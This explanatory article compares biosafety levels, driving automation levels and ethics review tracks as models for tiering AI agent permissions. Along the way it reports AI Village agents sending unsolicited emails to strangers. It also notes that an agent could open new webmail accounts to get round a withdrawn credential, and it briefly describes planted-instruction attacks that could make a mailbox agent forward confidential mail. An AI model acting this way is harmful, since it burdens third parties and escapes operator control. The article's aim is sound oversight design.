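# Biosafety levels, driving automation levels and ethics review categories as models for AI agent permissions

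## Three graded schemes and the idea of borrowing them for AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal using tools. The people who run one have to decide what it may do, including which files it may open, whether it may spend money and whom it may write to. Some of them look for an existing graded scheme in a field with longer experience of risk. Three candidates are the biosafety levels of laboratories, the driving automation levels of the car industry and the review categories of research ethics boards. None of these was designed for AI agents, and each grades something different.

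### What an AI agent is made of

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, which includes a thermostat. Sean Falconer, who works for the software vendor Confluent, quotes this definition in VentureBeat and gives a narrower one for present-day software, which requires a stream of input, a model that plans, a means of acting, and a goal. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent under this narrower definition because it has no wider goal and no tools to pursue one.

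In AI Village, a public experiment that the nonprofit Sage has run since April 2025, more than fifteen AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue goals such as organising an event. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes how the agents act. The model receives a prompt containing its situation, its own notes and the latest events. It replies in a fixed format that picks one action from a menu, such as typing text, clicking at given coordinates or sending a message. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and adds it to the next prompt. Because the model only produces text, all its actions pass through the server, where the operator (the person or organisation running the agent) can allow some and block others.

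Each item on that menu is a tool, a function the model can call to read, change or send something. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to another system that the AI agent may act through a certain account. The AI agents in the Village each have a Google Workspace account and a GitHub account, and they share a token for publishing websites. A sandbox is a computing environment where programs can reach only the files, networks and accounts that the operator allows. A permission is an action the operator allows the AI agent to take, or a resource it allows the agent to use, whatever else the agent may be able to do.

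*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces an email that combines most of these pieces, from a sender that called itself an autonomous AI agent. It said it had a rented server with full administrative rights, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, a metered budget for running the model, and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. It also said that three rules barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents or defeating identity checks, and posing as a human. The server and the wallet provided most of its capabilities. The rules limited what it was permitted to do, but none covered writing to strangers.

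### Why a plain yes or no is not enough

Reading a file and emailing a stranger are similar operations for an AI agent's software, each taking a few tool calls. If the agent opens the wrong file in its own project folder, there is nothing to undo. An email, however, leaves the operator's systems, takes up the time of someone who never agreed to take part, and stays in that person's inbox whatever the operator does next. The recipient is a third party, meaning anyone affected by an AI agent's action who is neither the agent's user nor its operator.

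In December 2025, the organisers of AI Village set its AI agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails to developers and educators before two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. Another email went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, who was furious. Willison (2025) reconstructed the steps from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent had found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a public code change, which makes GitHub show the author's email. Reading that page was harmless by itself, but the same agent could also send mail, so an operator who grades actions individually still has to consider their combined effect.

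Refusing the AI agents email altogether would have limited what the project could learn. Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the Village exists to find out how well AI agents do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event in person, and that these require contact with the outside world. A refusal may also fail. The organisers had told the AI agents to stop, but an instruction in the prompt withdraws permission without removing the ability. Willison first thought they should have disabled the accounts instead, then noticed that an AI agent with an unrestricted computer could open a browser and register for free webmail elsewhere. Withdrawing a credential does little while an agent can use a general-purpose tool to obtain another.

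The rules that Binksmith describes for the Village now lie in between. The AI agents don't need approval to install software or to answer people who wrote to them first. Before they approach a real person or post on a site meant for people, they must file a request that includes the recipient and the content, and a human approves it only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. The same tool therefore falls under two rules, depending on who started the conversation. Each step in a graded permission scheme like this is called a tier. The Village's scheme is still soft, since an AI agent whose request is rejected is only prompted not to go ahead.

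### The three schemes

Biosafety levels specify the barriers a laboratory needs around the pathogens it handles. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health publish them in a manual first issued in 1984, with a sixth edition in June 2020. The four levels run from BSL-1 to BSL-4, and each adds requirements to the one below. The trade magazine Lab Manager describes them as escalating combinations of work practices, containment equipment and building design. It also notes that laboratories handling the same microbe may need different levels because of the procedure, volume or concentration. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* calls the manual advisory rather than regulatory, while recognising that some may use it as a regulatory document.

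The six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5, specify who performs each part of driving and who takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued them in January 2014. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the current text together, published as SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). ISO has marked its edition for revision. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions and deals with its own failures. A level describes whichever feature is in use, so one car can pass through several levels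 in a single trip.

Research ethics review determines who must approve a study before it starts. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects. A timeline in John Carroll University's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study* dates the federal rules on IRB procedures to 1974. The current framework, the Common Rule, followed in 1991, and Health Information & the Law counts fifteen federal departments and agencies that wrote it into their own regulations. UC San Diego's *Level of Review* describes the rule's three tracks. Exempt studies fall into one of several federally defined categories and need no IRB review, although the university still registers them. Expedited studies go to a single reviewer instead of the full board, and the name does not refer to speed. All other studies go to a convened meeting of the full board.

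### Ladders that do not line up

The same level number can mean very different things in these schemes. BSL-4 is the strictest level of laboratory containment, while SAE Level 4 gives a driving system close to the greatest freedom it can have, with no person required to watch it. A "Level 4 AI agent" could therefore mean one that its operator tightly confines or one that its operator leaves unsupervised.

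| Scheme | Lowest step | Highest step | What grows on the way up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | BSL-1, basic barriers | BSL-4, the most barriers | Containment around the work |
| Driving automation levels | Level 0, the driver does everything | Level 5, the system drives wherever a skilled driver reasonably could | The system's share of the driving |
| Ethics review tracks | Exempt | Full board | How many people must consider the study beforehand |

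Terms, like numbers, can mean different things in different schemes. In research ethics, "minimal risk" means that harm is no more likely or greater than in daily life or routine examinations. In driving automation, a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash, such as being stopped on the road shoulder with the hazard lights on. A policy for AI agents that uses both terms needs to distinguish them clearly.

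A high level also doesn't reliably indicate danger. SAE International calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", and says a feature is not unsafe just because it fails to meet the definition of Level 4. UC San Diego sends some minimal-risk studies to the full committee only because they fit no expedited category.

Suppose one AI agent sorts scanned invoices overnight, unsupervised, in a sandbox with no network connection. Another drafts letters to customers from an ordinary office account, and a clerk reads each letter before sending it. The first arrangement relies on containment and the second on supervision, and either may be sensible. Rating each agent with a single number would hide which protection its operator relies on, which is the first thing anyone would need to know if the agent went wrong.

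### What borrowing offers and what it brings along

Falconer argues that designers of AI agents need not start from nothing, because other industries have worked for decades on describing a gradual handover from human to machine. A borrowed scheme also comes with a vocabulary that people have already used with each other. For *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with seven experts from research, industry and public policy, and reviewed manuals and media coverage. They concluded that the specialised terms make communication more efficient and that both makers and policymakers use them.

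Grading also keeps rules proportionate, with light rules for low-risk work and expensive precautions only where they are needed. It also gives laws defined categories to refer to. SAE International lists questions of scope in laws and policies among the purposes of its levels, because a legislator can write a rule for Level 3 and above without describing the machinery. The Common Rule goes furthest because it is itself law. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* describes its general requirement that an IRB review and approve research protocols.

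Borrowing these schemes causes trouble because their terms carry assumptions about their own fields. The driving levels depend on an operational design domain (ODD), the road, speed and weather conditions in which a feature is meant to work. Falconer asks what the "road" is for software that works across the internet, where sites change overnight, and calls this one of the biggest unsolved problems. He advises keeping AI agents to bounded problems with a limited set of tools, data sources and actions. That is sensible, though it gives up part of what makes a general-purpose AI agent useful.

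Ethics review depends on a protocol that someone can read in advance. The AI Village organisers set a broad goal on 22 December, and the AI agents chose most of their recipients as they went along, so a reviewer that morning would have had no list of recipients to check. Laboratory containment requires a boundary between inside and outside, but an AI agent with a browser and an email account already works on both sides of any such boundary.

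Kim and colleagues note that people still treat the SAE levels as a ranking, despite the standard's own disclaimer. They cite critics who think the numbering suggests that more automation is always better, and report a survey in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no Level 3 car had entered the European market. Product names and advertising probably explain much of that figure, but a numbered ladder for AI agents could easily be misread as a ranking too, with each higher tier looking like a promotion that a good product ought to earn. Even Falconer slips a little when he praises the SAE scheme for dividing responsibility between human and machine. SAE International describes its levels as technical rather than legal, so an operator who copies them still has to decide who is responsible for any damage.

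### The order of the task

A safer approach is to borrow one kind of protection from each scheme: containment from biosafety levels, supervision from driving automation levels, and prior review from research ethics. The order in which an operator sets them matters because each choice limits the options for the next.

The operator first chooses whether to grade the model, the whole deployment with its tools and credentials, or each individual action. Published schemes differ on this. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, for example, are loosely modelled on biosafety levels and start from the model's capabilities. If the operator doesn't specify what a tier grades, readers will interpret it differently.

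Containment comes next because it determines what the AI agent can reach. Supervision then has to cover only what the agent can still do within those limits, including who watches, who approves a step, and who takes over when something fails. The review track comes after both, because a reviewer cannot judge a deployment without knowing how its operator plans to contain and supervise it. Ethics boards already consider safeguards when choosing a review track. UC San Diego, for example, bars expedited review where exposure of the subjects' identities or answers could damage their finances, jobs or reputation, unless protections reduce the risks to privacy and confidentiality to a minimal level.

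The operator can then combine the three settings in one permission table that lists a containment tier, a supervision tier and a review track for each action. The next step is to revise the table, and AI Village is again a fair guide. From April to August 2025, any viewer could write to its AI agents in the group chat, and the organisers closed the chat once more capable models no longer needed the help. In December they barred unsolicited email, but the rules Binksmith now describes allow it again, case by case, with human approval.

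## Deciding whether the tier belongs to the model, the deployment or the action

An operator can assign a tier to the model, to the deployment (the model with its tools, credentials, data and the people around it) or to a kind of action, such as sending email. Assigning a tier to the model takes only one decision, and nobody can avoid it by describing the job differently, but the tier stays the same whatever the job is. A tier for the deployment also reflects the tools and data. Assigning tiers to kinds of action is the most precise option but requires many more decisions.

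### The model: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The best-known scheme for grading models is Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are loosely adapted from the biosafety levels. Anthropic (2023) set them out in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. Each level paired a description of dangerous capabilities with two sets of measures. Containment measures protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and deployment measures governed how people inside and outside the company could use the model.

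A program that only plays chess would be ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2 at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet add much to what a search engine offers. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous capabilities. The company committed to pause training before a model's capabilities exceeded its containment measures.

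A decision about a model applies to every use of it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Ordinary customers cannot get around such a pause by proposing a harmless project, so it delays harmless projects too. It also doesn't help an operator decide whether a model already on sale may send email.

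The label "ASL-3" had two meanings from the start. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it primarily meant a set of safety measures, as BSL-3 does, but that it was convenient to call a model "ASL-3" if its capabilities called for those measures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presented the levels as a classification of AI systems by capability, whereas *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, applies the term to the required mitigations. There is a similar confusion in laboratories between a pathogen's risk group and the biosafety level for working with it. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the capability-based meaning. Since then an ASL has been a group of safeguards, and the capabilities that trigger new safeguards have been called Capability Thresholds.

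Anthropic uses the levels for less now than it did in 2023. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, they only distinguish the safeguards the company maintains for existing models. The ASL-3 safeguards, for instance, include classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), access controls for trusted users and protection against theft of the weights. For future models, the company no longer lists controls by level, which it found too rigid. Instead, it describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, for example that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model.

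One reason for the change was that capability is hard to measure. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. That month Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this judgement was more subjective than it would like. The hard part of tiering by model is determining what the model can do, and applying the tier is simple after that.

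Anthropic's policy also covers how a model is used. The July version lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one of them concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model may meet that description in one deployment but not in another. The 2024 version already allowed different safeguards for general access, internal use and sufficiently trusted users.

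### The deployment: capability and allowed autonomy

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil compare AI agents with employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need approval first. The paper gives each system two ratings. The Autonomous Capability Level, C1 to C5, is what the system can do. The Allowed Autonomy Level, A1 to A5, is what the organisation lets it do, given the model, the software around it and the people and procedures it works among.

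| | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns results when called | Performs one bounded task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person defines | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way back or other mitigation for its actions |
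| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving single steps |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | Makes and executes decisions within a policy that people set beforehand |

A flowchart connects the two. Assessors first rate the system's capability, which caps its autonomy at the same number, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, how far people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what mitigations exist. If it isn't, they consider a lower level of autonomy. The process ends at A1, and if even that is too risky, the team has to redesign the application before deployment.

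Zheng and colleagues rate ExxonMobil's data engineering system C4, although each of its four specialised AI agents rates C3 by itself. The system finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that takes in live readings from drilling sensors. Another agent receives requests and passes them to the specialised ones. The system as a whole rates C4 because it can locate a gap, search the job logs for its cause and start a repair. An assessor who looked only at the individual agents, or at the model inside them, would have missed the capability that comes from connecting them.

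The company nevertheless runs the system at A3. A backfill job, which reloads missing data, can corrupt downstream systems, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. A supervisor therefore monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. Zheng and colleagues also consider A2 workable, where the system proposes repairs and people carry them out. They justify A3 by pointing out that staff can check the output against reliable data, that each specialised agent reasons in only three or four steps, and that repairs are reversible. The last point is weaker than it looks, because a repair can damage data unnoticed, and staff can't reverse the damage until someone notices it.

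A second system at the company answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2, so it may only advise. People cannot easily check its answers against an outside source, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either system, so the two cases illustrate the method without showing that it prevents harm. The first case also shows a limit of giving a deployment a single tier, because the supervisor has to approve "consequential" actions but A3 does not specify which actions count.

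### Scoring a deployment with TrustX ARC

Zheng and colleagues leave the judgement of acceptable risk to whatever questionnaire an organisation already has. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) provides such a questionnaire. An assessor first records the AI agent's name, industry, region and type, choosing from seven types such as knowledge assistant or transaction agent. The assessor then completes a checklist of six properties, including whether the agent pursues a goal and whether it can affect its environment. The checklist shows how agentic the system is but does not count towards the tier. Finally, the assessor picks an autonomy level from L1 to L5, based on how much the user still does.

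The main step is to score twelve dimensions from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

- autonomy, decision scope and action authority;
- temporal coupling, meaning whether one action sets off others;
- system reach, and blast radius (how widely a mistake can do harm);
- reversibility, persistence of memory and control over other agents;
- data sensitivity, aggregation risk (harm that builds up as information accumulates) and data egress paths, the ways in which data can leave.

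The assessor averages the scores over the dimensions that apply and notes the highest. An AI agent is in Tier 3 if it scores 3 on any dimension or has autonomy level L5. Otherwise, it is in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and autonomy level L3 or L4 can move a borderline case into Tier 2. Tier 1 requires a score of 1 on every dimension. A final checklist, covering matters such as personal data and credit decisions, affects only the recommended controls. The controls range from documentation and audit logs in Tier 1 to outside validation and continuous monitoring in Tier 3.

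Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average score cannot help to separate low from medium risk, although they write that it does. If all twelve dimensions score 1, the average is 1. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or 3, and that score already settles the tier. The assessor could therefore skip the average and look for the highest score.

Liu and colleagues use the highest score because they believe that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. Their example decision support system averages only 1.42 but falls in Tier 3 because it handles regulated data. The drawback is a crowded top tier, which holds four of their seven example types and groups a system that only advises a doctor with a self-driving car.

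The authors acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and one of their examples shows this. Their rubric assigns a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, but their transaction agent, a type that makes purchases and payments, gets a 1 for action authority and is placed in Tier 2. Anyone who applied the rubric literally would put it in Tier 3.

### The action: Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix

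In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for heads of cybersecurity teams, Zeltser (2026) considers an AI agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message. If the whole deployment had a single tier, either a person would have to approve every reading or the agent could delete messages unchecked.

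The matrix has a row for each workflow and a column for each of five decisions. In the first column, the security leader sets how independently the AI agent may act, separately for each kind of action, such as reading, sending or deleting. The five levels of independence are adapted from the SAE scheme. At L0 a person does all the work, at L1 the AI agent only recommends and drafts, and at the highest level it acts alone and people audit it afterwards. The second and third columns record who answers for the agent's actions and the point where someone can approve, override or roll back an action. The fourth records the harm that remains possible and the safeguard against it, and the fifth records the events that reopen the decision, along with an expiry date.

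Zeltser distinguishes an AI agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it). The mailbox agent could have the authority to delete messages but still have to wait for a person to confirm each deletion.

Ten workflows with four kinds of action each need forty settings if the tier belongs to the action, but only ten if it belongs to the deployment. Zeltser limits the work by grading kinds of action instead of individual actions, and by including only workflows in which mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. A team can start with a few rows. Even that would be progress for many, judging by a 2026 survey that Zeltser cites from the security training organisation SANS, in which 39 per cent of organisations described their use of generative AI for security tasks as informal, with no policy.

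Grading by action can miss harmful combinations, as the AI Village emails showed. Reading mailboxes is therefore less safe than Zeltser suggests. Liu and colleagues describe attacks in which someone plants instructions in material an AI agent will read. If the mailbox agent can also forward messages, an attacker might get it to send confidential mail out of the company. An assessor who scores the whole deployment for how sensitive its data is and how that data could leave is more likely to catch this than one who considers reading and forwarding separately.

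### One model, two jobs

Suppose a retailer uses one model, covered by its developer's ASL-3 safeguards, for two jobs. In the first, the model answers warehouse workers' questions from published product manuals. It keeps no memory between questions, and its only tool searches the manuals. In the second, it resolves customer complaints by reading order records, emailing customers and issuing refunds through an outside payment company.

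| Scheme | Manuals | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Zheng and colleagues | C2, so A2 at most | C4, but A3 or A2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Tier 1 | Tier 3 |
| Zeltser | Probably no row | One row, with separate settings for reading, emailing and refunding |

The model's safeguards rightly stay the same whatever job it does, because a thief who steals the weights gets the same model. But they help little with refunds. Anthropic says its ASL-3 deployment standard is primarily about chemical and biological weapons.

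Even the capability rating changes on the ExxonMobil scale, because assessors rate the whole system and the manuals job has no tools for taking action. The complaints job could run at A3 if a clerk approves refunds, or at A2 if the AI agent only recommends refunds and the clerk pays them.

Under ARC, the manuals job scores 1 throughout, while the complaints job scores 3 on at least action authority and reach into another company's system. If the retailer has a clerk approve every refund and email, the autonomy score drops to 1, but the system stays in Tier 3 because it still reaches the payment company. That is reasonable for a measure of how much control a deployment needs, but it means an ARC tier cannot serve as a record of what the AI agent may do.

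Zeltser's matrix can serve as that record. The retailer can let the AI agent read orders and acknowledge complaints by itself but make it wait for a clerk before it pays anyone.

### Reading capability as permission

The retailer's easiest mistake would be to conclude that a model may issue refunds because it is capable and has its developer's safeguards in place. On the ExxonMobil scale, this would mean reading C4 as A4. Nobody would then review individual payments, so if the AI agent misunderstood the rule on damaged goods, it would repeat the error in every such case until someone checked the accounts.

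The mistake is particularly easy to make when the retailer upgrades its model. Suppose a new model lifts the complaints system from C3 to C4. If permission follows capability, the AI agent gains freedom that nobody decided to give it. With separate ratings for capability and permission, the upgrade raises the maximum permission the agent could be given but doesn't change the permission it has.

The opposite mistake, familiar from AI Village, would be to forbid refunds while the AI agent still holds the password for the payment account. ExxonMobil backs its A3 rating with technical controls. The data engineering system passes the user's identity to each tool, so the tool can check what that person may do. The software also limits how many times the agents can loop and keeps a log that nobody can alter.

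For a general-purpose AI agent, the tier should depend on the kind of action, because the same agent may read, write, pay and delete within an hour, and these actions have very different consequences. The model and the deployment still matter as limits. Before setting the tiers, an operator can rule out models that are too unreliable for the job or lack adequate safeguards, then check the whole deployment for dangerous combinations. For example, if the agent reads mail from strangers and can also write to anyone, sending email should get a stricter tier than it would need in a deployment that handles only the operator's own documents.

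## How laboratories choose a biosafety level

A risk group classifies a pathogen, while a biosafety level applies to a particular piece of work. The level is therefore more like a tier for a kind of action than a tier for an AI model.

### What each level adds

Primary physical barriers protect the worker at the bench. The main one is the biological safety cabinet, an enclosed, ventilated workspace that filters its exhaust air. Secondary barriers are part of the building and protect people outside the room. The table shows what each level adds to the one below, based on Lab Manager's summary of BMBL, the manual that CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish.

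| Level | Practices | Primary barriers | Secondary barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Handwashing, no food or drink, mechanical pipetting, treatment of infectious waste | None required; coat, gloves and eye protection as needed | A sink for handwashing |
| BSL-2 | Controlled access, a written biosafety manual, strict rules for needles and other sharps | Safety cabinet for work that may splash or create aerosols | Autoclave (steam steriliser), eyewash, lockable self-closing doors |
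| BSL-3 | Stricter access, decontamination of clothing before laundering, baseline blood samples from staff at risk | Cabinet or other enclosure for all open work; respirators where the assessment calls for them | Double-door entry, air that flows inwards and does not recirculate |
| BSL-4 | Change of clothing on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | Class III cabinet, the most enclosed type, or another cabinet plus an air-supplied full-body suit | Separate building or isolated zone with its own ventilation, filtered exhaust and sealed surfaces |

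The main difference between BSL-2 and BSL-3 is the risk of airborne infection. BSL-2 suits pathogens that infect people through cuts, swallowing or the eyes, nose and mouth. BSL-3 is for pathogens that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. An aerosol, a suspension of particles or droplets fine enough to hang in the air, can reach a person who never touched the sample, so a BSL-3 room needs inward airflow as well as a biosafety cabinet. BSL-4 is for life-threatening pathogens that spread through the air, and for some that nobody yet understands.

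Each biosafety level includes the requirements of the levels below it, so a BSL-3 laboratory still needs the sink, the autoclave and the rules on needles. North Dakota State University's *Summary of Recommended Biosafety Levels for Infectious Agents* begins its entry for BSL-2 practices with "BSL-1 practice plus". Lab Manager says that failures at BSL-3 facilities are far more often lapses in these basics than engineering failures, though it gives no figures.

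### From pathogen to level

BMBL gives laboratory supervisors five steps, which Berkeley Lab, a research laboratory in California, repeats in its safety manual. Supervisors first ask how easily the pathogen infects people, how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether vaccines or treatments exist. The pathogen's published risk group is a useful starting point, but Berkeley Lab does not let researchers assume that an unlisted organism belongs in the lowest group. When there is too little information to judge the risk, CDC advises considering extra safeguards until more data are available.

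Supervisors then look at the procedure. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood. Spinning or blending a sample can create aerosols, needles can pierce skin, and a larger or more concentrated sample contains more infectious particles. At this stage, WHO assesses the likelihood of an exposure separately from its consequences. If a tiny dose can infect someone, an exposure will have worse consequences but is no more likely to happen, because its likelihood depends on the work.

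After considering both sets of hazards, the supervisor chooses a level and any extra controls. Berkeley Lab calls this the final determination, but the level is provisional because two more checks follow. First, the supervisor has to confirm that the workers are proficient and that the safety equipment works. CDC includes the training, technical skill and "good habits" of everyone in the laboratory in this judgement. Then a biosafety professional, a subject expert and the institution's biosafety committee review the assessment.

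Lab Manager advises supervisors to record their reasoning as well as the level. When someone later wants to grow ten times as much virus, a file that lists only "BSL-2" is of little use. If it also records that BSL-2 was enough because the volumes were small, the next supervisor can see that the reason no longer holds.

### The HIV example

HIV shows how much the procedure matters. The University of Maryland's *Retroviruses, including Human and Simian Immunodeficiency Viruses (HIV and SIV)* (2021) reproduces the advice from BMBL's 2009 edition, which divides the work three ways:

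- Staff handle blood-contaminated clinical specimens, body fluids and tissues at BSL-2.
- They use a BSL-2 facility with BSL-3 practices to grow research quantities of the virus, to handle concentrated virus or to carry out procedures that may produce droplets or aerosols.
- They work fully at BSL-3 with large volumes, or when they prepare concentrated virus.

A hospital technician testing a blood sample and a researcher producing a concentrated form of the same virus therefore need safeguards two levels apart. HIV spreads mainly through blood and sexual contact. The 2009 text does not settle whether people can catch it by breathing it in, so the stricter rules for aerosols are partly a precaution.

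However, laboratory workers can also be infected doing routine work outside research laboratories. By June 1998, CDC had documented 16 US laboratory workers who caught HIV at work, all of them clinical workers. The figure doesn't show that clinical work is riskier than research, because it doesn't include the number of people doing each.

A BSL-2 room run with BSL-3 practices is often called BSL-2+. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses this arrangement for some work with HIV. BMBL does not define BSL-2+, and Lab Manager warns that the term can mean different things at different institutions. Anyone who receives a sample from a BSL-2+ laboratory should ask which practices it has added.

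### Risk groups are an input

The Government of Canada puts HIV in risk group 3, but US guidance allows routine diagnostic work with it at BSL-2. The two can differ because the risk group describes what the virus can do to people, while the biosafety level describes how staff should carry out a particular job with it. At Vanderbilt, material that may contain a risk group 3 pathogen needs BSL-3 if the pathogen spreads by inhalation or if health authorities require it. Otherwise, a lower level with enhanced practices may be enough.

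People can easily confuse risk groups with biosafety levels because both scales run from 1 to 4 and the numbers usually match. Laboratories typically handle risk group 2 pathogens at BSL-2, for example. Copying the number across therefore often gives the right level, but it fails when the procedure is unusual, such as when a laboratory concentrates a pathogen that it normally sees only in small clinical samples. Lab Manager suggests telling the two apart by checking whether the number describes an organism, which means it is a risk group, or a room or procedure, which means it is a biosafety level.

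### WHO's alternative to the four levels

Earlier editions of WHO's manual used both risk groups and biosafety levels. In the 2020 edition, WHO explained that this had led readers to think a pathogen's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level, when the actual risk also depends on the procedure and the staff's competence. WHO therefore reorganised the manual around risk assessment.

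Under the new approach, a laboratory first estimates the initial risk, which combines the likelihood and consequences of an exposure or release with no controls in place. It then decides how much risk is acceptable within national law. If the initial risk is too high, the laboratory adds controls and estimates what remains, called the residual risk. It repeats this until the residual risk is acceptable or it abandons the work.

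The controls come in three sets. Core requirements apply to all work with biological agents, and WHO expects them to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic laboratories. They include good microbiological practice, training, protective clothing and basic facilities. A laboratory adds heightened control measures, such as a cabinet or respirator for a procedure that creates aerosols, to address specific hazards. Maximum containment measures are for very high risks, especially where a release could be catastrophic. Only a few laboratories in the world can provide them, and WHO says experienced international experts need to consider each case individually.

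WHO illustrates the method with these examples. Unless otherwise noted, the pathogen in each row spreads through the air, infects at a low dose and responds to treatment.

| Work | Initial risk | Example controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sputum sample | Very low | Core requirements | Very low |
| Growing bacteria on solid medium to test antibiotics | Medium | Core plus respiratory protection | Low |
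| Growing less than 50 ml, including resistant strains | High | Core plus safety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | High | Core plus cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |
| Similar work with a globally eradicated pathogen | Very high | Maximum containment | Medium |

The job in the last row has the strictest controls, but its remaining risk is still medium, so a reader cannot tell from the controls alone how safe a job is.

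WHO still ranks controls as core, heightened or maximum. The main change is at the heightened level, where a laboratory chooses controls one by one instead of adopting a whole package. A laboratory in a poor country can buy a cabinet for its one dangerous procedure without rebuilding its ventilation. WHO also warns that controls can add risks. For example, several layers of protective clothing make hands clumsier and may be hard to remove without contamination.

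The American manual, BMBL, keeps the four levels, but its approach is closer to WHO's than it looks. The foreword that CDC publishes with BMBL names "protocol-driven risk assessment" as its core principle and acknowledges that no single document can cover every combination of risks and controls. A laboratory that follows BMBL correctly assesses the work before choosing a level. WHO's version makes the assessment harder to skip because it has no numbered levels to copy.

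The risk-based approach also requires more of the people doing the assessment. In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) support the approach but say it is hard to put into practice, because people resist change, do not know the methods and differ in how much risk they tolerate. One of them coordinated the WHO manual, which gives their criticism some weight. Two careful laboratories could assess the same experiment and choose different controls, whereas a fixed package of controls at least gives inspectors something definite to check.

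### What the infection records show

WHO, citing an earlier review, attributes most recent laboratory-associated infections to human factors rather than malfunctioning engineering controls. The causes it lists include missing or misused protective equipment, ignored risk assessments, needlestick injuries and poor training.

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and online reports covering a longer period and found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, with 51 pathogens. They also counted 16 incidents in which a pathogen escaped the laboratory's containment. Procedural errors accounted for 69.3 per cent of the infections. These errors included wearing the wrong protective equipment, sniffing a culture dish and washing hands badly after taking off gloves. Risk group 2 pathogens caused 81.2 per cent of the infections, and risk group 4 pathogens, the most dangerous, caused three.

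The 69 per cent figure depends heavily on one bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium, which caused 154 of the 309 infections, including 109 in a single outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and employees of clinical laboratories across 38 US states. Without that bacterium, procedural errors would account for about 41 per cent of infections, still the largest share. The category also includes suspected errors, and the reviewers' list of causes for infections has no entry for failed ventilation or equipment. Their data therefore cannot show what share of infections resulted from human error and what share from engineering failures.

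The counts also don't show which pathogens are most dangerous to work with, because nobody knows how many people handled each one without falling ill. Far more laboratories handle *Salmonella* than Ebola virus. The sample is skewed toward the United States, which had 238 of the 309 cases. Blacksell and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public reports biases their results.

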